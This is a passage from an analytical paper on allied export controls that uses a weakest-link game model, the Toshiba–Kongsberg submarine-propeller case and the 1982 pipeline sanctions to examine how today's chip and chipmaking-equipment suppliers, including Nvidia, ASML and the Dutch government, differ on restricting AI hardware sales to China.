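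The exceptions of the 1970s are harder to interpret. Lind and Mastanduno report that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too, which the model predicts when members expect less care from one another. But détente also made the Soviet Union look less dangerous to all members at once, so they would have relaxed their controls even without watching their allies.

An attempted embargo on steel pipe in 1962 suggests that the weakest-link model is too strict for some goods. The United States wanted to delay an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe, and worked through NATO because it knew that Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel contracts they had already signed, while Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling. The embargo still delayed the pipeline by about a year, which would not have happened if the least restrictive ally alone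 had determined the result. The embargo also led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

The model also leaves out the orders that a careless member can take from a careful one. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, and a French firm eventually won the contract. Suppose that C also wins orders worth 1 for each unit of care it takes below its allies' level. If all members took the same level of care and that level were above 1, C would gain by taking less. The best equilibrium would fall from 2 to 1, and the total payoff from 34 to 18.5. Firms could see the same incentive. Japan's Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were already selling similar ones.

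## The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

Toshiba Machine's change of mind led to the best-documented breach of CoCom's rules. In 1983 and 1984 the company, a Japanese toolmaker just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation, supplied the Soviet Union with eight large machines for cutting ships' propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computers that guided at least four of them. Both firms lied to get their export licences, and both governments found out only when someone else told them.

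### An order for Leningrad

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, dates the first approach to autumn 1979. The Soviet trading agency Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export because Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn export officials' attention.

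In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for about $17 million. Each stood two storeys high and could shape a propeller up to 11 metres across. The machines could control the movement of the rotating cutting tool and the metal in nine separate directions, or axes, at once, which suited them to the complicated curves of a propeller blade. CoCom let its members sell such equipment to the Soviet bloc only if it controlled no more than two axes. The Soviet buyers insisted on controllers from Kongsberg, which signed a contract worth about $2 million on 24 April 1981.

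Both firms told licensing officials that the equipment consisted of two-axis models for civilian use in Leningrad, but it went to the city's Baltic shipyard. Officials in Tokyo and Oslo checked the companies' forms but could not inspect the goods. Smugglers usually shipped through a third country, but the two firms didn't even do that. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips over 18 months to install the machines. A second order followed in April 1983. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four five-axis propeller machines for $10.7 million and disguised them as drilling machines.

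Wicken attributes Kongsberg's part in the sale to the troubles of the division that made the controllers. The division had hardly ever made a profit, and it specialised in the multi-axis controls that CoCom barred from the Soviet market. Many European engineers and businessmen also saw the rules as a way for Americans to hold back their competitors. A Norwegian trade paper complained that American computers went to the Soviet Union almost freely, while Norwegian firms had to slow theirs down before exporting them. Kongsberg closed the division anyway in 1985.

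### What the French sales changed

Kongsberg controllers had reached the Baltic shipyard years earlier. Between 1974 and 1976 the company sold the Soviet Union 32 of them, mostly for five-axis machines from the French firm Ratier-Forest. These machines cut propellers, propeller models and turbine blades. At a CoCom meeting in 1976, American and British officials argued that the rules covered the machines. France disagreed and had never asked for permission.

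These were probably the French sales that changed Toshiba Machine's mind. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that French officials defended the sale that influenced the company by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente had been "in vogue", and that CoCom "did not work very well". When the scandal broke, Toshiba, which had an interest in sharing the blame, claimed publicly that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for making submarine propellers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*.

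Toshiba Machine's managers could have cared about security and still made the sale. Suppose, for illustration, that they valued the profit at 3 and the harm to Japan at 10. Refusing prevents that harm only if nobody else sells the Soviet Union a similar machine. If they think there is an even chance that someone will, refusing prevents an expected harm of 5, which is more than the profit, so they refuse. If news from France raises their estimate to nine in ten, the expected harm prevented falls to 1, and they sell. An ally in the weakest-link game reasons the same way when it reduces its precautions to the level of its least careful partner.

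The news may also have influenced Toshiba Machine more simply, by showing that a competitor was winning orders and getting away with it. The company sold nine-axis machines, while the French firm Ratier-Forest had sold five-axis ones, so the profit from outdoing a rival probably mattered as well as the wish to match one.

French laxity weakened Norway's controls more directly. When a firm sends a controlled part to an allied country, the firm's government is supposed to obtain a certificate in which the other government takes responsibility for any re-export. CoCom made clear in 1976 that Norway needed these certificates for Kongsberg's shipments to France. But Norwegian officials kept approving shipments without them, leaving the checks to the French government, which didn't think the rules applied.

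### From denial to sledgehammers

Kumagai, who had represented Wako Koeki in Moscow, lost his job and reportedly threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba Machine paid him. The company didn't pay, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials maintained that they had worked out what had happened from other clues.

*The Toshiba Case* (1990), a declassified article by a CIA officer, describes what followed. American officials took their evidence to Japan by mid-1986 and again in December. Japan denied the sale both times, relying the second time on information from Toshiba, and denied it again early in 1987. It opened an investigation only after the American press reported the sale that spring.

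The Americans raised the sale with Norway at a CoCom meeting in late January 1987. Norwegian officials were sceptical because earlier American accusations had proved unfounded. The defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, recalled warnings about "wolves where there were no wolves". The trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's licence applications but found nothing wrong, because the company had falsified them. The police began investigating in March and confirmed the American account that spring.

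The affair added to existing anger in Washington about the trade deficit with Japan. The House of Representatives voted 415 to 1 for one proposal against the firms and their governments. Nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol on 1 July (Bown, 2023, *The Return of Export Controls*). The chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned at about the same time, though the company said it had known nothing of the sales. A lawyer Toshiba hired to investigate told The Christian Science Monitor that the highest level of Toshiba Machine had authorised the sales.

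The main penalties were:

| Imposed by | On | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese government, May 1987 | Toshiba Machine | One-year ban on exports to communist countries |
| Japanese government, May 1987 | C. Itoh | Three-month ban on machine-tool exports to the Soviet bloc |
| Tokyo court, March 1988 | Toshiba Machine | Fine of 2 million yen, about $15,700 |
| Tokyo court, March 1988 | Two Toshiba Machine executives | Suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year |
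| Norwegian government, 1987 | Kongsberg's trading company | Closure |
| US Congress, August 1988 | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | Three-year ban on selling to the United States |
| US Congress, August 1988 | The same firms and Toshiba Corporation | Three-year ban on business with the US government |

The fine was less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains that Japan had three years to prosecute the sale of the machines, which ran out before police arrested anyone. The court could convict the company only of later supplying parts and software. Japan's denials had used up time for prosecution, because an investigation in mid-1986 could still have covered machines exported since mid-1983.

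The export ban hurt the company far more. King's College London estimates that it cost the company over $100 million, more than three times the value of both orders. Japan later lifted the ban for sales to China.

The Senate had wanted to ban all Toshiba products for two to five years. IBM, General Electric and other American companies lobbied against the ban, and Apple pointed out that it depended on Toshiba for a printer. According to *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023), Toshiba Corporation lost only its government business under the final law and could still sell to American consumers.

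### More violations than one

Norway wanted to convince Washington that it could deal with Kongsberg itself, so its police examined 141 controllers that the company had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974. In October 1987 they reported that Kongsberg had broken CoCom's rules by selling 112 of them.

That number exaggerates the damage. It includes the 32 early controllers, for which the police didn't blame Kongsberg because the rules had been unclear. It also includes about 60 controllers for three-axis machines, which members usually licensed, though Kongsberg had never asked permission. Wicken counts 17 controllers that gave the Soviet Union something the rules would have denied it. Four of them were used in Toshiba Machine's nine-axis machines. Ten others went on French five-axis machines under contracts from the early 1980s, so the French sales hadn't stopped when Toshiba Machine joined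 in.

Kongsberg had also worked with toolmakers in West Germany, Italy and Britain, and Bown reports that the allied governments found more offences when they investigated. CIA analysts found strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had been passing microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979, which Japan denied. With so many members breaking the rules, stricter controls in Japan alone might have done little more than send the orders elsewhere.

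### How much quieter the submarines became

American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its previous level. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO's specialists could once hear a Soviet submarine from 200 miles away but could now hear one only from 10. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to make up for it. A White House text from September 1987 also linked the machines to "the Soviet program to quiet submarines" (Reagan Library, 1987).

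But that programme was much older than the sale. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that the noise of Soviet submarines had halved every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, they would become 20 times quieter in 13 years without a sudden breakthrough. The Oscar class, which Norway's chief of defence listed among the quieter new types, appeared in 1981, before Toshiba Machine had delivered anything. According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials contradicted one another about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale.

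The Soviet Union also had help from John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who spied for it for 17 years. The secrets he passed on included how the navy tracked submarines and where it kept its listening equipment. The navy secretary, John Lehman, put much of the blame on Walker, while the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, blamed the machines. Both may have been right, because in Wrubel's account Walker's information alerted the Soviet Union to how much noise its propellers made, and it then looked for tools to make better ones.

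Norwegian and American experts thought that Soviet engineers already knew how to design a quiet propeller and could finish one by hand, as American yards still largely did. But hand finishing is slow, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines, so the machines probably helped mainly by letting it make good propellers faster. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the navy, credited most of the progress to Soviet engineers but thought Western production technology had helped. Wicken judges that most of the noise from a nuclear submarine comes from its machinery rather than its propeller.

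It is uncertain which machines made the submarine propellers. Wrubel reports that American officials came to believe the five-axis machines had made them and the nine-axis machines had been used for aircraft carriers. If so, the French five-axis machines in the same shipyard may have been capable of similar work since the mid-1970s, in which case Toshiba Machine added capacity rather than a new ability.

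The dollar estimates of the cost are the least reliable. King's College London puts it between $1 billion and $100 billion. The US Navy had already spent or budgeted $15 billion on new ways of detecting submarines between 1983 and 1987, so it would have borne much of the cost even without the sale. *The Toshiba Case* adds that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the CIA's findings to argue for more spending on submarines.

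### Reform after the event

Both governments moved to tighten their controls within months of the scandal. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, gave prosecutors up to five years to bring a case, and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway had no law against breaking CoCom's rules, so prosecutors could charge Kongsberg's sales manager, Bernard Green, only with giving false information. The government proposed to make such breaches a crime, to extend the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten, and to add about 50% to its licensing staff, which by one count numbered six.

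American pressure clearly had some effect, at least in Japan, which had dismissed private approaches for most of a year. But both countries began their reforms well before Congress passed its sanctions, so the threat of punishment and the public embarrassment must have prompted the reforms. Norway's police had started investigating even before Congress took up the case.

The affair is weaker evidence that penalties deter. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had little reason to expect penalties in 1981, because the United States had let earlier evasions go unpunished. The 1988 law allowed the US government to sue future violators for the cost of restoring its military position, but the Berlin Wall fell the next year, before the law had much chance to deter anyone.

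All eight machines were already in Soviet hands by the end of 1984, a year before Kumagai wrote his letter, and no fine or export ban could bring them back. Heavier penalties don't solve the problem of late detection, and Bown points out that they can give an ally more reason to veto listing a technology, because its firms would then face severe punishment for selling it.

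## Why today's suppliers want different levels of control

In the three-ally example, A, B and C want different levels of carefulness because they differ in *b*, the value they put on containment, and *c*, the cost of providing it. For the states that supply frontier AI, *b* depends mainly on how much they fear China, while *c* depends on the sales they would give up, the retaliation they expect and how easily their laws let them act. Nobody has measured these things in a common unit, so we can say whether a government leans toward tighter or looser control, but not by how much.

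### Fear of China and trade with it

CoCom's members had an easier choice than today's suppliers. The Soviet army was stationed in the middle of Germany, and trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10% of the members' total trade. China threatens most of today's suppliers less directly and is a major customer of all of them. Lind and Mastanduno conclude in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the United States has more at stake than its partners in the military rivalry with China, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade. This fits the Netherlands and Germany well but Taiwan poorly.

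The United States treats China as its main rival, and its largest chip company can do without Chinese customers. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. The share is small partly because of export controls. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of his call with investors, equal to more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue at the time.

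The Netherlands is far from China and worries more about Russia. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from the 42% that the Taipei Times (2025) reported for the third quarter of 2025. Revenue from China has not fallen as fast as its share, because ASML's total sales are growing. TMTPost's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右* (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief said in July that expected Chinese revenue had risen since the start of the year, though the expected share had not. The Dutch government has become more outspoken against strict controls even as China's share of ASML's sales has shrunk, which suggests that sales alone do not determine its position.

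Japan sells similar equipment but has more to fear from China, its neighbour. The two countries dispute some islands, and Japan hosts the American forces that would probably fight in a war over Taiwan. South Korea's main military worry is North Korea, which it wants China to help restrain. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory-chip factories in China, so angering Beijing would put those factories at risk as well as future orders.

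Taiwan has the most to fear from China, which claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. If the threat were all that mattered, Taiwan would want controls more than any other supplier. But it depends on American weapons and support, and much of what its factories make belongs to American firms. TSMC manufactured the chips that Nvidia sold to China in 2026, so Taiwan's view of the danger did not determine where they went.

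German companies supply parts for ASML's machines, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, so they lose business when ASML does. But Germany has more to lose outside the chip industry. Its carmakers and machine builders sell heavily in China, and Beijing could punish them if Germany restricted exports of chipmaking parts such as lasers.

### Retaliation

In March 2022 China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that closer Dutch alignment with American export controls would have consequences and that China "won't just swallow this". *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this as one of many such threats.

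China's best means of retaliating is its hold on minerals. It refines nearly all the world's gallium and most of its germanium and rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips, lasers, magnets and other products. In 2010, rare-earth shipments from China to Japan stopped during a dispute over a fishing boat. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls on chipmaking machines, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August.

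The United States is vulnerable too. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to their affiliates. China announced broad limits on rare-earth exports in October, and in November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the American suspension until 10 January 2027.

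Under the weakest-link rule, an outsider gets the most from a threat by aiming it at the least willing member. Suppose A, B and C are at their best equilibrium of 2, and China threatens to punish C if C goes above 1. C gains only 0.5 from being at 2 instead of 1, so a threatened loss of slightly more than 0.5 would make it cut back. A and B then follow, and the group's total payoff falls from 34 to 18.5. China never has to carry out the threat, and it does not need to threaten A, which would accept a loss of up to 10.5 before cutting back.

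### What the law allows

Allied controls might be looser simply because allied laws are weaker. CSIS compared the powers that governments had in early 2025:

| | Can it control new items? | Can it blacklist buyers? | Can it control goods made abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands and Germany | Yes, for public security or human rights | Only through sanctions | No real equivalent |
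| Japan | Yes | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | No real equivalent |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but less broadly than the United States | No real equivalent |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, but less broadly than the United States | No real equivalent |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States controls some goods made abroad through the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers certain foreign products made with American technology. A country without such a rule can lose control of a product when its firms move production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by legally making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries.

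Allied controls also have a gap in services. The United States requires its citizens and companies to get a licence before helping China make advanced chips, on the grounds that the work could support weapons of mass destruction. Its allies have similar rules for weapons programmes but do not think they cover chipmaking. A Dutch or Japanese engineer could therefore do work in a Chinese factory that an American would need a licence to do. Lind and Mastanduno report that the second Trump administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining machines in China. South Korea and Taiwan have partly filled the gap with other laws, such as a South Korean act that protects industrial technology.

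These differences matter, but they don't explain why allies were slow to use the powers they had. Japan used a 1949 law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch government used an existing European Union regulation. Both announced their plans in March 2023, five months after the American controls, but Japan did not enforce its rules until July and the Netherlands until September. Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion a year earlier, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

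CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority does not fully explain the gap between the United States and its allies. Governments also need enough staff to enforce controls and the will to adopt them. CSIS leaves open whether allied reluctance or poor American diplomacy caused the delay in 2023. Willingness also affects how strictly governments apply a rule once it is in place. American officials presume they will refuse to license advanced chips for China, so the licence requirement works as a ban. Japan's equipment controls carried no such presumption.

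When CSIS made its comparison, no ally had publicly blacklisted Chinese AI or chip companies. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to its existing blacklist. Taiwan already had the legal power to do this but had chosen not to use it.

### When the leader is the careless one

The United States has made the largest recent exceptions for AI chips, and in some years of the 1970s it asked for almost half of CoCom's exceptions. This record is a reason not to assume that the United States is A and some smaller ally is C.

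The H20 was a slower chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China within American export limits. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for it, and Nvidia (2026) records a $4.5 billion charge on the H20 for that quarter. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and it later asked for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia still sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

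President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, announcing that the United States would allow China to buy Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip in return for a 25% fee, as the legal news site JD Supra recounts. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would now judge each application on its merits if the exporter showed that the sales would not delay any American customer's order and that China would receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers had. An independent American laboratory also had to test each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

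Most of these conditions protect American customers and the American lead in computing. They would not stop an approved Chinese company from training a dangerous model. The easier treatment applied only to chips exported from the United States. By default, officials would still refuse to approve the same chips if they were shipped to China from any other country, including Taiwan. Sending the chips through the United States let the US government test them and collect its 25% as a tariff.

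According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government then held back most of the imports to reduce dependence on American technology. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Together they would have nearly as much processing power as all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March. Nvidia stopped shipping that month without saying why or for how long. If the exception has done only limited damage to containment so far, that is largely because Beijing restricted the imports.

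The administration gave economic and strategic reasons for the sales. Trump said they would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will write software for those chips and have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

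Critics in Washington wanted to deprive Chinese developers of computing power and thought the sales threw away an American advantage. It didn't help the administration that prosecutors unsealed a case against smugglers of H100s and H200s on the day of Trump's announcement, and members of Congress later demanded an explanation of the new policy, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*.

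By November 2026 American policy was tightening again, with the new rule on remote access to chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. Nvidia disclosed its $2.4 billion of Chinese sales the next day. The two statements are compatible, because the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but an ally could understandably find the policy hard to follow.

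### What allies make of the exceptions

An ally with few intelligence sources of its own in China must rely partly on Washington to judge the danger. When Washington licenses powerful chips for a fee, it suggests that the danger is smaller than American diplomats had claimed. This lowers the ally's *b* and therefore the level of carefulness it prefers.

Reversals also damage trust, even in an ally that agrees about the danger. Suppose A drops from 2 to 1, the others follow, and A later announces that it is going back to 2. C would also like everyone at 2, but it should move only if it thinks the chance that the others will be there is above 75%. American policy on chips for China has changed direction at least twice since April 2025, so C could reasonably put the chance below that and stay at 1.

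Allies also have no say in American exceptions, whereas the other members of CoCom voted on them. No ally had a vote on the H200 when Washington eased its rules for Nvidia, which made about 2% of its revenue from licensed sales to China. Washington was meanwhile pressing the Dutch to restrict a company that expected to make 20% of its revenue there.

An ally's own controls are still useful. Leaks of compute mostly add to one another, so a Dutch refusal to sell a machine still reduces China's total by roughly as much as it did before the H200 sales. But the Dutch can fairly say that the burden is lopsided. It is hard to tell how much the H200 decision has affected allied policy, since the Netherlands was already criticising American restrictions in 2023.

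### The case for refusing

The Dutch government has made the most direct case for refusing to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. On 26 November 2026 its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would make allies do so, went "way too far". *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "We will not simply be told what to do."

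From the Dutch government's perspective, the Netherlands has been a careful ally. It has never let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023 it introduced controls on some older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and it has tightened them several times since. ASML's remaining sales to China help pay for its research, and every maker of advanced chips depends on the company. Sjoerdsma also argued that the bill would harm chip industries elsewhere in Europe, and that Europe must not fall behind in semiconductors if it wants to succeed in AI.

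The Dutch might also ask what the controls are for. An ally can want to keep a dangerous capability from a hostile government without wanting to pay for America's lead over its competitors. American officials have often treated these two aims as one. In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that America was a couple of years ahead of China and would not let it catch up. European law allows a member state to restrict exports to protect public security. A Dutch minister has to justify each restriction to the Dutch parliament on that ground, and preserving another country's lead does not obviously qualify.

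Stricter controls could also defeat their own purpose. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the American bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If China succeeded, the Netherlands would lose both the customer and the ability to cut off its supplies in a crisis.

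James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, gives historical examples of controls that backfired. When the United States blocked exports of satellites to China, including European ones with American parts, European manufacturers developed their own parts and advertised satellites free of American restrictions. Turkey built a successful drone industry after Washington refused to sell it drones. Lewis also says that tighter machine-tool controls after the submarine-propeller affair drove American toolmakers out of business, but this is doubtful because they were already losing ground to Japanese competitors. His examples are also mostly failures, though he grants that controls on the know-how for military jet engines worked.

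The argument about Chinese competitors is weaker than it looks, because China is trying to develop its own machines whether or not ASML sells it more, and the sales help it make chips in the meantime. TMTPost reports that the extra Chinese demand ASML saw in 2026 came mainly from makers of logic chips for the domestic market. Logic chips include ordinary processors as well as AI chips, but Chinese factories can use DUV machines to make fairly advanced ones by printing each layer in several steps. A government that expects the most dangerous AI systems within two or three years should accept a stronger Chinese toolmaking industry in 2035 in exchange for delay, while one that expects a rivalry lasting decades might not.

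Washington is in a weak position to press this point because it justified the H200 sales with much the same argument that ASML uses for its machines. The argument is weaker for ASML, though, because an H200 adds a fixed amount of compute, while a DUV machine can make chips for many years.

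## Threats against allies, from the 1982 pipeline to the MATCH Act

If arguments don't persuade an ally to tighten its controls, the others can threaten it, but not with the loss of their protection. Containment is a public good, so A and B could deny it to C only by loosening their own controls, which would hurt them more than it hurt C. If the group fell from its best equilibrium of 2 to 0, C would lose 2, B would lose 10 and A would lose 22.

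Even if C believed that A and B would abandon containment permanently, it wouldn't move to the joint optimum of 6.67, because its payoff there is −8.9, compared with 0 under no containment. The threat could at most persuade C to accept a common level of 4, where its payoff is also 0. C would also have reason to doubt the threat, because after a collapse all three members would want to return to a level of 2.

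A useful penalty therefore has to fall on C alone. A could put tariffs on C's goods, for example, or refuse to sell C's firms the parts they need.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose C agrees to a level of care and then quietly provides less. Let *g* be what it gains by doing so, *p* the probability that the others find out, and *F* the penalty if they do. C keeps its promise if

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*

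This condition is standard in the economics of crime, which treats criminals as weighing their average gains and losses. Applying it to allies assumes that governments do the same and that pride doesn't affect their decisions.

If the agreed level is *x*, C does best by dropping back to 2, which gains it (*x* − 2)²/2. At the joint optimum that is 10.9, so with a 25% chance of detection the penalty must be at least 43.6. The required penalties for this and two lower targets are:

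| Agreed level | C's gain from shirking | Penalty if detection is certain | Penalty at 50% | Penalty at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 6.67 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 21.8 | 43.6 |

Threats are much easier to use when they demand less. Raising the common level from 2 to 4 would give the group two thirds of the possible improvement and require less than a fifth of the penalty needed for the full improvement.

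The chance of detection depends on how well members can monitor one another and on how C shirks. If C openly refuses to adopt a rule, everyone knows, and a penalty of 10.9 is enough to deter it. If C adopts the rule but grants licences too freely, the others may not notice for years. A penalty just large enough to stop open refusal could therefore push C into lax enforcement.

China can also threaten C. If complying would bring Chinese retaliation that harms C by 5, C's gain from shirking rises to 15.9, and the penalty needed to deter shirking at a 25% chance of detection rises to 63.6.

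### When an ally believes a threat

A also loses something by carrying out a threat, such as trade with C. Once C has refused, A benefits from punishing it only if this changes C's mind or impresses others. Suppose A loses 10 by punishing C. C's agreement to 6.67 is worth 35.8 to A, so A should punish C only if it thinks the chance that C will give in is above 28%. C therefore has a reason to say it won't give in, whatever it intends.

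A has to threaten a larger penalty if C doubts that A would act on what it found. At 25% detection, the penalty must double to 87.1 if C puts the chance at one half.

A could remove some of this doubt by passing a law that requires its officials to act. The law would also have to lift the penalty once C complied, since otherwise C would gain nothing by giving in. But if C refused anyway, A would have to impose a penalty it no longer wanted to impose.

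### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In 1982 the United States tried to force its closest allies to follow its export controls, and backed down within five months. West European energy companies were arranging to buy Siberian gas through a new pipeline about 4,500 kilometres long. European banks lent the Soviet Union money to build it, and European factories had orders for the pipe and the compressors. The Reagan administration feared that the gas would earn Moscow hard currency and make Western Europe dependent on it.

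Poland's communist government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. Reagan blamed Moscow, and on 29 December he suspended licences for American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric could no longer supply rotors for the turbines that would drive the pipeline's compressors. But several European firms built turbines to General Electric's design under licence. One French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could also make the rotors, so an embargo on American exports alone might only have moved the work to France.

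On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American licences. The ban applied even to contracts these firms had signed before the sanctions. European leaders were especially angry because they had met Reagan at Versailles less than two weeks earlier and thought they had reached a compromise on lending to the Soviet bloc.

The allies responded by ordering their firms to break the American rules. Britain, under Margaret Thatcher, used a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade to forbid four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, from complying. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver the compressors it had built, and the first three left Le Havre on 26 August. West Germany and Italy also wanted their firms to honour their contracts. The European Community formally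 protested to Washington that the measures violated international law.

A Dutch court came to a similar view that September. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had refused to deliver geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, because they were going to the Soviet Union. The court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver them, holding that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale.

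Washington did punish the firms. On the day the compressors sailed, it barred Dresser France and another French company, Creusot-Loire, from obtaining American goods and technology. It soon narrowed the ban to oil and gas equipment, then imposed similar bans on British, Italian and West German firms. On 13 November Reagan lifted all the pipeline sanctions. He said the allies had agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen CoCom, and to review their lending. The French government replied the same day that it wasn't a party to the agreement. Soviet gas began flowing through the pipeline to Western Europe in 1984.

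Washington was certain to detect the shipments, since the firms made them openly and on their governments' instructions. The threat failed because the penalty was too small to outweigh the contracts at a time of high unemployment, and because the allies had good reason to think it wouldn't last. Four large governments were defying Washington together, so it couldn't isolate any of them. The United States was also still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan had lifted a grain embargo in 1981, and in July 1982 he offered to extend the grain agreement for another year. European governments could reasonably ask why their workers should give up Soviet orders when American farmers didn't have to, much as the Dutch can now ask about Nvidia's H200 chips.

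European governments learned that they could win by acting together, and their firms learned that an American licence could become a liability in the middle of a contract. In Washington, critics of the sanctions concluded that they had harmed the alliance more than the pipeline, and in 1985 Congress limited the president's power to break existing contracts for reasons of foreign policy. Supporters could point out that the allies accepted new CoCom limits on computers in 1984, though it is hard to say how much the sanctions contributed.

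The 1982 pipeline dispute is an imperfect guide to AI containment. The allies did not agree that Soviet gas sales were dangerous, so most of them saw no shared good to protect. Pressure might work better on an ally that agrees there is a danger and disagrees only about how much to give up to prevent it.

### Reaching foreign firms through American technology

The foreign direct product rule gives Washington more power over foreign companies than it had in 1982. It can cover goods made directly with American technology or software, and also goods from a factory whose essential equipment was made with that technology. A related rule covers foreign goods that contain controlled American parts. The threshold for most goods going to China is more than 25% of the value.

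The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 but affected few companies until 2020, when the United States used it against Huawei. TSMC in Taiwan stopped making Huawei's chips. It couldn't run its factories without American machines, and its government didn't order it to keep selling. The Europeans could defy Washington in 1982 because they could finish a turbine without further American help, but nobody can yet run an advanced chip factory without it.

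The Bureau of Industry and Security then widened the rule's reach in three steps:

| Date | Main extension |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips made abroad with American technology and bound for China, and a wider range of goods for supercomputers or for 28 listed Chinese organisations |
| October 2023 | The same AI chips when bound for many other countries, or for companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operate; certain chip-printing machines with any American content, if bound for advanced chip production |
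| December 2024 | Many foreign-made chipmaking machines bound for China, including some covered only because they contain a chip made with American technology |

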